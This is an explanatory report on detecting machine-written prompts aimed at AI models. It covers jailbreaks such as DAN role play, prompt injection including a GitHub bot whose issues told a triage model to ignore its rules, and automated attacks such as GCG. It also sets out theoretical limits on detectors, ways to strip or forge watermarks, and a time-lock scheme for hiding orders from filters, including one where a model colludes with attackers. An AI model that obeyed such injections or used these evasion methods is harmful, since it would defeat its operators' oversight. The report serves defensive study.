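# Detecting AI-written inputs aimed at other AI systems

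## Machine-written prompts and the reasons to look for them

A prompt is the text that a person or a program gives a large language model to act on, such as a question, a list of instructions, or a long document with a request at the end. Many of the prompts that models receive are now machine-written, meaning that their wording came from a program or another AI model. Plenty of these are part of ordinary work. Others are written to find ways past a model's safeguards, copy its abilities or use up its owner's computing power, and they are the reason to want software that can recognise machine-written prompts.

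Companies train their chat models to refuse some requests, such as help with malware. Many also run a filter that checks inputs before or while the model reads them, and can block or flag them. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model do what its safeguards forbid. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best known, which asks ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", and then asks the character the forbidden question.

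In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a job for somebody else, such as a web page, an email or a file of code. The user may never see them. A jailbreaker wants unsafe output, but an injection can be aimed at anything the user did not ask for, even a reply in another language, as *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The danger grows with agents, which are AI models that act through tools over many steps. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser, so a hidden instruction that fools it can lead to a bad action as well as a bad answer.

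### Author, sender and content

It is easy to run together who wrote a prompt, what sent it and what it asks for. All eight combinations can occur.

| Who wrote it | What sent it | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Harmless | A tenant types a question about a lease |
| Person | Person | Forbidden | Someone pastes in a jailbreak from a forum and adds a question about malware |
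| Person | Software | Harmless | A nightly script runs one fixed instruction over the day's support tickets |
| Person | Software | Forbidden | A script replays the forum jailbreak with a hundred different harmful questions |
| AI | Person | Harmless | A non-native speaker has a chatbot polish her question before she sends it |
| AI | Person | Forbidden | Someone has one chatbot invent an innocent-sounding excuse and pastes it into another |
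| AI | Software | Harmless | A coding agent asks a second model to review its work |
| AI | Software | Forbidden | An agent writes and posts hidden instructions aimed at another company's model |

A perfect detector of machine authorship would flag the bottom four rows, two of which are harmless, and would miss the forum jailbreak both times. A perfect detector of automated traffic (requests sent by software, regardless of who or what wrote them) would flag a different set of four, again including two harmless ones.

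A case much like the bottom row occurred in February 2026 on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. An account named hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" (InfoQ, *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects*, 2026), targeted several well-known projects. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe the attack from inside one target, the software company Datadog. They counted 16 proposed code changes, two issues (GitHub's term for bug reports and requests) and eight comments across nine code repositories. The two issues contained instructions for the AI model that Datadog uses to sort incoming reports, including orders to ignore its rules and put the attacker's label on every open issue. The model, Anthropic's Claude, identified both issues as manipulation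 and continued sorting.

Claude could recognize the attack from the request itself, without knowing who had written it. The account behind the request claimed to run on a Claude model. If that was true, Claude ignored an attack written by another Claude instance, but outsiders cannot confirm the claim from the wording, and a person may have directed the whole attack. The attacker had more success with an ordinary software flaw in another Datadog repository, where a malicious file name caused a command to run. Limited permissions contained the damage, and a detector of machine-written prompts would not have affected that part of the attack.

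It can also be unclear whether a text counts as machine-written. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that researchers have never agreed on what "LLM-generated text" means. Most definitions include paraphrase and translation, but detectors are mostly trained on what models write in response to simple, direct requests. If a person drafts a prompt in French, has a model translate it and then fixes two sentences, there may be no correct label for the result.

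### From role play to automated search

People wrote the early jailbreaks themselves and shared them, so any number of users could send the same text. Yu and colleagues gathered 448 from forums and code-sharing sites. About four fifths relied on pretending. Of these, 141 set up a character or a fictional scene, and 218 told the model to simulate some other AI, usually one without rules. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) drew on JailbreakChat, a website where users uploaded such prompts and voted for the ones that worked.

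Yu and colleagues also watched 92 people write jailbreaks, in four groups of 23 divided by self-rated expertise and by whether they could use ChatGPT as a helper. Each participant had unlimited tries to get GPT-3.5 to produce a believable fake news story. Novices mostly began by asking directly, which failed every time. Many then found ways to disguise the request that worked, some of them new to the researchers. The AI helper made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.1159). Yu and colleagues attribute this to how well people did without it, but with only 46 people on each side, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. ChatGPT refused when nine participants asked it to write the whole jailbreak, but those who asked for pieces, such as a plausible excuse, got them.

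One participant passed messages back and forth between the helper and the target, so that each refusal shaped the next attempt. Yu and colleagues then automated a similar loop, in which an assistant model rewrote a failed prompt, the target answered, and another model rated the harm in the answer from 1 to 10. The cycle repeated up to 100 times. They started with 766 prompts that had failed when people used them, and 729 (95%) eventually succeeded. The other 37 were bare requests of a sentence or two. Much of the change from "no significant difference" probably comes from persistence, since few people will reword the same request a hundred times. The result also covers only one task on a model that is long out of date.

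Since then both sides have automated. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it built to attack its own models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) explains that GPT-Red sends a prompt, reads the response, discards what fails and develops what works. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, and that it uses the attacks to train its production models. Some of the most capable machine-written attacks are therefore authorised. In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, against the best-defended systems.

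The defences have improved too. AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried, but by AISI's measure, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reports that injections against its Claude Opus 5 working as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. As breaking a model takes more attempts, attacks typed by hand become impractical sooner than attacks run by a program.

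### What repeated tries are worth

Suppose an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,000 prompts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 3,000 prompts, it rises to about 95%. A person sending one prompt a minute would need almost 17 hours to send the first 1,000, while a program can send them in parallel and then start again with a new target.

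One in 1,000 is not a fanciful rate. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, those in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports. That is one in 2,000. Indirect attacks, hidden in material the model reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time. (These are rates in a test environment and do not give the odds of a real breach.)

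Real tries are not independent, so the formula can mislead badly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan for a model from late 2025. A strong attack got through 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independence would predict 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The likely reason for the gap is that some targets are harder than others, and an attack that has failed forty times on a hard target will probably fail again. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes newer figures that are also below the prediction. Opus 5 fell to 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% within 15, where independence predicts about 3%.

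The formula can also underestimate the chance of success. It assumes that later tries are no more likely to succeed than the first, but a search that learns from each refusal is designed to improve its later tries.

### Why look for the author at all

An automated search fails many times before it succeeds, which gives defenders a chance to stop it. If a filter could recognise the failed attempts as one machine's work, it could cut the search off early, without understanding the trick that would eventually have worked. Attacking agents give defenders a similar chance. Claude refused both of hackerbot-claw's attempts, but Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 of a 21.7% chance that at least one of 100 injection attempts succeeds, so a second line of evidence would help.

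Copying a model is harder for any filter that reads content to catch. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which can take a great many questions, none of them objectionable. Requests that waste computing power are hard to catch for the same reason, since the thousandth harmless request takes as much computing power to answer as the first. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of a web service built for 100 requests a second, which has to drop some if it receives 200. In both cases, the harm comes from the volume of requests. A script that fills in templates written by a person does as much damage as one that sends AI-written prompts, so machine-written wording would serve only as a clue to automated sending, which a defender may be able to observe more directly.

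### How to score a detector

A detector can miss inputs it should flag, or flag innocent ones. Its true positive rate is the share of machine-written (or malicious) inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent inputs that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate.

Piet and colleagues built a jailbreak filter with a true positive rate of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It was nearly flawless on their test data, where roughly one prompt in six was a jailbreak. But if only one message in 10,000 were a jailbreak, about ten in every eleven flags would be wrong. A million messages would then contain 100 jailbreaks, nearly all of which the filter would catch, and 999,900 innocent messages, of which it would flag about 1,000.

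Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a cut-off that balances flagging human text against missing machine text. AUROC summarizes performance over all cut-offs. It is the chance that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC can vary a great deal with the model that wrote the text. Geng and Poibeau cite a test in which one detector, Binoculars, had an AUROC of at least 0.88 on text from several models but 0.55 on text from Claude.

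### The case against

The filter that Piet and colleagues built detects whether a prompt is a jailbreak, which is what the operator wants to know, without identifying who wrote it. Filters of this type also have a good record in practice. The talk *State of Jailbreaks*, from the research group FAR.AI, attributes the large gains in robustness more to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful interactions, than to models becoming more capable.

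Content filters do become less accurate over time. A filter that Piet and colleagues trained once and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Their data also excluded attacks optimised by a program, and they assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the filter. But retraining the filter weekly on its own labels reversed most of the decline. To catch new types of attack, they built a second check that attaches the suspect part of a prompt to known harmful questions and tests whether a model starts answering them. This check did better than the filter on unfamiliar attacks, including program-generated ones, and like the filter it used no evidence about authorship.

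Geng and Poibeau collect evidence that detectors mistake human writing for AI text, and that these errors disproportionately affect non-native English speakers. One detector flagged up to 8% of genuine scientific abstracts. With prompts, even a correct detection can do harm, because some people use AI to draft honest ones. The non-native speaker in the table did use a chatbot to polish her question, so a detector that flags it is correct, but a filter that blocks it for that reason turns away a legitimate user.

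Legitimate software raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Hamsen and colleagues count more than 10,000 public GitHub workflows that call Claude through a single add-on, and bots now make about 57% of web requests, according to Cloudflare figures in The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. Blocking all machines would block a large share of customers. Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, says there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans", and sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them. It still calls the ability to detect automation critical for managing load and stopping abuse, but it wants to learn how a client behaves and what it intends, not whether a machine wrote its words.

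## What theory says about telling human and machine prompts apart

A filter based on a prompt's text alone can identify machine writing only where machines and people write differently. "Translate this into French" could come from either, and no analysis of those four words can show which. Statisticians can measure how much two sources of text differ, and that difference limits how accurate any such filter can be.

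### Total variation distance

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains the measure with two imaginary lotteries. One draws from everything people might write and the other from everything an AI model might write, and each text has its own probability in each lottery. Someone tosses a coin to choose a lottery and draws a text, and the detector has to identify which lottery it came from. Even with every probability exactly right, the detector can do no better than pick the lottery more likely to produce that text.

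Suppose that only three prompts were possible:

| Prompt | Share of human prompts | Share of machine prompts | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this article" | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| "Translate this into French" | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| "List three counterarguments" | 20% | 30% | 20% |

The detector should label the request for a summary "human" and the request for counterarguments "machine", and it can give the translation either label. It errs whenever the text came from the less likely lottery. The last column adds up to 90%, which is the overlap between the two sources. Since a coin chose the lottery, the detector errs half that often, or 45% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

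Total variation distance (TV) is what the overlap leaves over, here 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Adding up the differences between the human and machine columns (10, 0 and 10 points) and halving the total gives the same answer. A TV of 0 means that the two sources are identical, and 1 means that they have no text in common. The smallest possible average error is therefore

½(1 − TV).

Schnell calls this a standard result in statistics. A better algorithm can get closer to the limit but cannot pass it. Zero error is possible only if the TV is 1, meaning that machines write only prompts no person could write.

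### Ceilings on detection

An operator usually cares less about average error than about how many machine prompts the detector catches at a tolerable false positive rate. TV limits this too, because it is also the largest possible difference between the probabilities that a machine prompt and a human prompt fall in the same set of texts. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.1 and the operator accepts a 1% false positive rate, the detector can catch at most 11% of machine prompts.

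Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC. They took the highest true positive rate allowed at each false positive rate from 0 to 1 and calculated the area under the resulting line:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

At a TV of 0.1 that comes to 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not far above guessing. The limits loosen as the sources move apart:

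| TV | Smallest average error | Most machine prompts caught at 1% false positives | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 11% | 0.595 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 31% | 0.755 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 51% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 91% | 0.995 |

The last two columns are upper limits, and even the best possible detector may fall well short of them. With the three prompts above, the best way to keep false positives at 1% is to flag "List three counterarguments" one time in twenty, which catches only 1.5% of machine prompts. A detector could get close to 11% only if the machine prompts differed by including texts that people never write, as when a machine copies human prompts perfectly nine times in ten and uses a phrase no person would use the tenth time.

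Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between real human and machine prompts, because there are far too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each. Sadasivan and colleagues made a simpler comparison using GPT-2, a family of models from 2019. They sorted its vocabulary into five groups, replaced every word or word fragment with its group, and compared the resulting patterns with those in text from the web. Larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to the human patterns. But using only five groups discards most of what distinguishes one text from another, so the full texts could be much further apart. The argument that detection will get harder as models improve also assumes that the models are imitating people. An attacker can train or instruct a model to do that, but a commercial chatbot's ordinary style will not necessarily become more like its users' writing.

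One objection to the bound is that AI models do not choose words truly at random. They use a pseudorandom generator, a formula that stretches a short starting number into a long stream of random-looking digits. The number of possible starting numbers is limited, so a model can produce only a limited set of texts. A person is extremely unlikely to write exactly one of them, so TV would be almost 1. Sadasivan and colleagues accept this, but reply that a detector would need an infeasible amount of computing to exploit it. If TV counts only the differences that a detector could find in a reasonable time, the bound still holds with a negligible correction.

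### Many prompts from one source

These ceilings apply to a detector that is given only one text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a defender often has many texts to test.

A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time also have a TV of 0.1. One toss gives almost no evidence of which coin someone is using. But over 100 tosses, the fair coin averages 50 heads and the biased one 60, each with a standard deviation of about 5. A detector that counts heads has an AUROC of about 0.92 after 100 tosses and 0.998 after 400.

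Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A)),

where A is the AUROC that the defender wants. At a TV of 0.1, 1/TV² is 100, so the defender needs something on the order of 100 prompts. At 0.05 it is 400, and at 0.01 it is 10,000. These are rough guides. With 100 tosses and a 1% false positive rate, the head-counting detector catches fewer than 40% of biased coins, while with 400 it catches about 95%. A defender can also get by with fewer if the difference is concentrated. If a tenth of machine prompts contain a phrase that people never use, 22 prompts give a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

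The basic result assumes that all the prompts come from one source and are independent of each other. Chakraborty and colleagues have in mind a Twitter account with a long history of posts, which either a bot or a person wrote. In their own tests, two texts were easier to classify than one, which is consistent with the result. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document depend on one another and that a detector often cannot get more samples. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to related texts, but the detector then needs more texts when the related groups are larger or more strongly connected. In the extreme case, a script sends one template a hundred times, changing only the name. The hundred copies give little more evidence about who wrote the template than one copy would, although the repetition itself suggests a script.

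The prompts also have to come from a single source. If a machine wrote only half the prompts on an account, the distance between that account and a human one is half as large, and telling them apart takes four times as many prompts. This can happen without anyone trying to hide anything, such as when a company's staff and software share an account.

An attacker can make detection harder by spreading prompts over many accounts. A thousand prompts from one account give the defender a thousand tosses of the same coin, but if each prompt comes from a different account, the defender gets only one toss per account and the 11% ceiling applies again. At ten prompts per account, the AUROC in the coin example is only about 0.67. The defender could pool all the traffic to estimate what share is machine-written, but that would not identify which prompts to block. To combine evidence across accounts,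 the defender has to work out which ones belong together from payment details, network addresses or timing, and those clues may be more useful than the text of the prompts.

Pooling therefore works better against distillation than against prompt injection. Distillation gives the defender plenty of samples, and an attacker needs money and effort to set up extra accounts. A prompt injection may be a single paragraph on a web page, with no associated account and no second sample to collect.

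### Many kinds of human writer

The lotteries also simplify human writing. Schnell argues that it has no single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist working in a second language write differently. In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) works out what follows when a detector has no information about which kind of person wrote the text.

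The same arithmetic applies to each group of writers separately. If a detector catches 80% of machine text and a group's writing is at a TV of 0.1 from machine text, the detector must flag at least 70% of what that group writes without AI. If the group accounts for one prompt in 100 and the detector never flags anyone else, its overall false positive rate could be as low as 0.7%, which looks excellent even though most of the group's prompts are blocked.

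Garland gives the example of a university where 10% of students have writing at a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 from AI text. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of honest essays on average. If the university caps the false positive rate at 1% for every student, and the writing closest to AI text is at a TV of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the distances directly.

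There is evidence that detectors mistake human writing for AI writing, though how often varies with the setting. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI involvement made the essays look more human. But another group built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test, and reported near-perfect separation and no sign of bias against non-native speakers. A detector tuned to one well-understood population can evidently do much better than a general one, but a public chatbot receives prompts from everybody.

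According to Garland, even if AI models stopped changing, some people would still write like them, and no detector working only from a single text sample could avoid the trade-off. More evidence, such as other writing by the same person, helps. Garland also recommends measuring false positives separately for each group, which is easier for a university than for a chat service that does not know its users' first languages. If a classifier fails to separate a group's writing from AI text, that does not prove the two are indistinguishable, because the classifier may be a poor one.

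Human and machine prompts are probably harder to tell apart than human and machine essays. Garland expects human and machine writing to be more alike on narrow tasks, which leave both less room to vary. Many prompts are narrow in this way because they consist of a single instruction. Geng and Poibeau also report that detectors tend to do worse on short texts.

Machine writing also varies. Schnell notes that a model's output changes with its version, instructions, settings and any later revision. Garland assumes that a detector's designer can at least collect samples of the AI text to be detected. That is plausible when students use a few popular chatbots, but an attacker can pick an obscure model and tell it to write like a teenager.

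### What counts as machine-written

All these calculations require someone to label texts as human or machine before measuring how far apart the two groups are. Geng and Poibeau collect definitions of machine text from three papers, and these would divide texts differently. One includes any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which covers a person's own prompt after a grammar check. Another requires a neural language model, which excludes the output of a script that fills in templates. A third requires the text to be cohesive and grammatical, which would exclude the gibberish strings that some attack programs produce, even though no person wrote them.

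Prompts are even harder to classify when a person and an AI system both contributed to them. Schnell imagines one writer who takes an outline from an AI system but writes every sentence, and another who supplies the argument, gets a draft back and rebuilds each paragraph. A yes-or-no label can't record all of this history, and a detector trained on such labels learns whatever rule the labellers applied. It can score very well on its test data and still not make the distinction the operator needs.

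The two categories overlap wherever the boundary is drawn. The machine category includes text that reads like a person's if human prompts lightly edited by AI count as machine-written, and counting AI drafts that people have heavily edited as human puts text that reads like a model's in the human category. Geng and Poibeau cite evidence that detection gets less accurate as people revise more.

Some of these cases may not matter to an operator worried about attacks. A machine-written jailbreak is just as dangerous after a person changes three words, and the operator wants to stop it whether it is labeled human or machine.

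### Watermarks

A watermark deliberately increases TV. Instead of looking for accidental differences between human and machine text, the maker of a model adds one.

Sadasivan and colleagues describe a well-known watermarking method. At each step, a secret formula uses the preceding token (a word or piece of a word) to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but software that knows the formula can count the green tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green. A person who writes 200 tokens will use about 100 green ones, give or take 7. If the watermarked model picks green 70% of the time, it will produce about 140, which a person would almost never do by chance. With only 20 tokens, the model will produce about 14 green ones and a person about 10, give or take 2. A person will reach 14 by chance fairly often, so the watermark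 is harder to detect in short prompts.

Watermark detection can work very well on longer text. In one test, it caught 99.8% of AI text at a 1% false positive rate when distinguishing it from human news articles. But it can't detect text from a model without a watermark, and an attacker can choose such a model. Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that every major model would need a watermark. The company receiving a prompt would also need access to other companies' detection software, since the watermark formulas are secret.

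Paraphrasing weakens a watermark because it replaces many of the tokens that carry it. In tests on older models with passages of about 300 tokens, Sadasivan and colleagues had a second AI model paraphrase watermarked text up to five times. Detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Five rounds took about 36 seconds per passage, and human raters judged that about 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well. An attacker can therefore write a prompt with a powerful watermarked model, then paraphrase it with a weaker model that has no watermark. Some paraphrases will spoil the attack, but a program can test them and keep those that still work.

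People can also forge watermarks. The same researchers sent a watermarked model a million queries, estimated the green lists for 181 common words, and built a tool that helps a person write text that the detector wrongly flags as the model's. A watermark is therefore not quite proof of where a text came from.

### When attacks are rare

The error rate of ½(1 − TV) assumes equal numbers of human and machine texts. Attacks are much rarer than innocent prompts, so most flags can be wrong, as with the jailbreak filter that Piet and colleagues built. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 90% of malicious prompts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it flags 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 innocent ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right.

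Most of the filter's flags are wrong mainly because of its false positive rate. If it still caught 90% of attacks, that rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half its flags to be right. The share of correct flags also depends on the mixture of human and AI text. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of the essays are AI-generated, 16% of its flags are right, and if half are, 95% are right. A score such as "98% AI-generated" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what mixture the detector's designers assumed, and it may not be a probability at all.

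Machine authorship on its own is a poor sign of malice. Suppose machines wrote 20% of the 100,000 prompts, including all 100 malicious ones. A detector that identified machine authorship perfectly would flag 20,000 prompts, and only 0.5% of them would be malicious, compared with 8% of the prompts flagged by the imperfect filter.

Authorship detection could still be useful as a second piece of evidence. If the filter's 999 false alarms were as likely to be machine-written as other innocent prompts, about 200 of them would be. Acting only on prompts that both checks flagged would leave 90 real attacks and about 200 false alarms, so roughly 31% of the flags would be right. These numbers overstate the benefit, since some real attackers write their own prompts and no real detector is perfect. Two checks that read the same words may also make the same mistakes, so the second would help less.

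### Filters weaker than the model they protect

Total variation measures whether a difference exists. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a filter has enough time to find it. They consider an untrusted model with a filter in front of it. The filter's designers can query the model while they train the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internals and has less computing power than the model.

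Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a source of harmful prompts, about as quick to run, and a model that obeys those harmful prompts. No filter much faster than that model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are messages that the sender can lock quickly but that nobody else can open without a set amount of work. The standard design squares a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after each division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else must do the squarings one after another, and that extra computers do not help.

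The proof uses such a puzzle to hide an order inside ordinary prose. A language model picks each word with the help of random digits. The attacker's program replaces those digits with an encrypted order whose key is the answer to the puzzle. Since the encrypted digits look random, the prompt reads like any other from the innocent source. The target model contains a procedure that works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the order and carries it out. A filter would have to solve the puzzle even to detect the order, and it does not have enough time. As with pseudorandom generators, a difference exists, and a filter with unlimited time could easily find it.

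Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions in which the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or the model publishes a key for attackers to use, the filter fails even when it has more computing power than the model, as long as it cannot break the encryption. These versions need weaker assumptions. The shared-key version assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the published-key version assumes only that public-key encryption is possible.

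Rewriting each prompt before the model sees it may not remove hidden instructions. Ball and colleagues show that if a watermark can survive a certain kind of edit, an attacker can use the same technique to get an instruction past a filter that makes those edits. For example, attackers could use a watermarking technique that survives paraphrasing to hide instructions from a filter that paraphrases.

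The theorem shows that there are models no filter of the kind it covers can protect. The proof constructs one with a built-in decoder, but it does not imply that ordinary training produces such a decoder. The theorem gives no error rate for any filter in use. It is also not about whether a human or a machine wrote a prompt, because the innocent prompts in the proof come from a language model too. It leaves open what a defender could do with a filter as powerful as the model, access to the model's internal workings, or records of how an account behaves.

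Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in contrived ways, but they argue that contrived weaknesses often become real. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed only theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. This is a fair reason for caution, but it is not evidence that encrypted prompts work on today's models.

The problem also arises in more ordinary cases, without cryptography, because operators prefer small, cheap filters, and a large model may be able to interpret a rare language or an improvised code that a small filter cannot. A larger filter would close that gap but cost more. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as capable as the model would raise the question of who checks the filter, and conclude that the model's own judgment has to be part of the defence. Datadog's issue-sorting model provided that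 kind of defence against hackerbot-claw.

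## Experiments on detectors that read one prompt at a time

Real detectors can fall well short of the theoretical limits, so researchers test them on fixed sets of texts. These are the easiest conditions a detector will face, because nobody rewrites the texts to get past it. The simplest detectors look for gibberish because the best-known automated attack of 2023 produced it.

### The perplexity filter

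The 2023 attack, known as GCG, adds a string of tokens to the end of a forbidden request. A program repeatedly swaps tokens in the string and keeps the swaps that make the target model more likely to comply. The process doesn't favor readable text, so the result usually looks like random words and punctuation.

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that are too surprising to a language model. The model reads the prompt from left to right. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the filter notes the probability of the one that actually does. The filter then averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm:

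perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token)),

where n is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4, the same as if the model had been guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

A long prompt can hide a short burst of gibberish. If a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.25 each, adding four odd ones with a probability of 0.0001 each raises its perplexity only from 4 to about 5.4. A threshold low enough to catch that would also block a lot of normal writing. Another version of the filter therefore cuts the prompt into short windows, scores each separately, and blocks the prompt if any window is above the threshold.

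| Tokens scored together | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 100 ordinary tokens | 4 |
| All 104 tokens | 5.4 |
| A window of ten, with all four odd tokens and six ordinary ones | 91 |
| A window of only the four odd tokens | 10,000 |

The scores depend on where the windows fall. If a boundary splits the odd tokens into two pairs, each ten-token window scores only about 19. A 20-token GCG string is easier to catch because it always fills at least one ten-token window.

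Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions of the perplexity filter on five small chat models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. This threshold let all of those requests through, so they tested only whether the filter caught the gibberish that the attack added.

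The filter stopped nearly all of the attack prompts. Without it, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% of the time on Guanaco, the two models the program had used to build its strings. When the filter scored whole prompts, 1% of the attack prompts got through on one of the five models and none got through on the others. The windowed version stopped all of them.

Jain and colleagues found that the filters also blocked legitimate prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt version blocked 6.3% on average and the windowed version 8.9%. The rate depended heavily on which model supplied the probabilities. The windowed filter blocked 16% with Guanaco but only 2.5% with ChatGLM. Jain and colleagues consider blocking one legitimate request in ten untenable, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

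These results are for strings that the attack program built without regard to the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can try to keep perplexity low, but many attackers don't need to because their jailbreaks are already in plain English.

### Jailbreaks in plain English

For *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own design. Many of these use a fictional scene or a character with no rules. Pratap and colleagues tried each prompt on six open models with a windowed perplexity filter at five thresholds, which produced 3,000 records. The filter detected none of the jailbreaks, and the jailbreak succeeded in 346 of the records.

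The 346 successes include repeats of the same jailbreak, because each pairing of a prompt and a model appears once per threshold. There were an average of about 69 successes per threshold, out of 600 pairings. The success rate was low mostly because the models themselves refused most of the prompts. With no defence in place, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56.

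The paper says that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered another 803 records without any score above the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with a detector that never flagged anything, so the exact rates deserve some caution. The main result is still unsurprising, and the researchers who first proposed the perplexity filter had already acknowledged that it fails on jailbreaks written by people. They built it for strings like those from GCG, nearly 90% of which had a perplexity above 1,000 in their measurements.

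The audit also covered defences that alter the prompt. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, swaps random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's answers. This works against GCG because a few wrong characters ruin the string. But a story about a chemist with no rules still makes sense with a few typos. On average, the jailbreak success rate was 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.3% without it. On Phi-4, jailbreaks succeeded 38 times with the defence and 24 times without. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of the prompt and checks whether what remains is an obvious harmful request. Deleting half the prompt was no more effective than deleting a tenth, because the attack was spread across the prompt.

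Pratap and colleagues report that the jailbreaks' perplexity was at or below the range of ordinary prompts. If so, the filter could not catch most of the jailbreaks at any threshold without also blocking most honest users. They did not measure how often the filter flags honest prompts. They also did not sort the jailbreaks by whether a person or a machine wrote them, so the audit cannot show how well the filter separates human-written jailbreaks from machine-written ones.

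A filter of this type should do even worse on prompts that a chatbot wrote. A chatbot writes by repeatedly choosing tokens that it rates as probable. Another language model trained on similar text will usually assign them high probability too, so the perplexity is low. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, print a comment by the model Mistral-7B with a perplexity of only about 19. People use rarer words, make typos and change the subject, so their writing tends to have higher perplexity. An operator who lowered the threshold enough to block chatbot prose would block a lot of human writing first.

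Of the two main kinds of machine-written attack, GCG strings are far less predictable than human writing, while chatbot prose is usually somewhat more predictable.

### Looking for text that is too predictable

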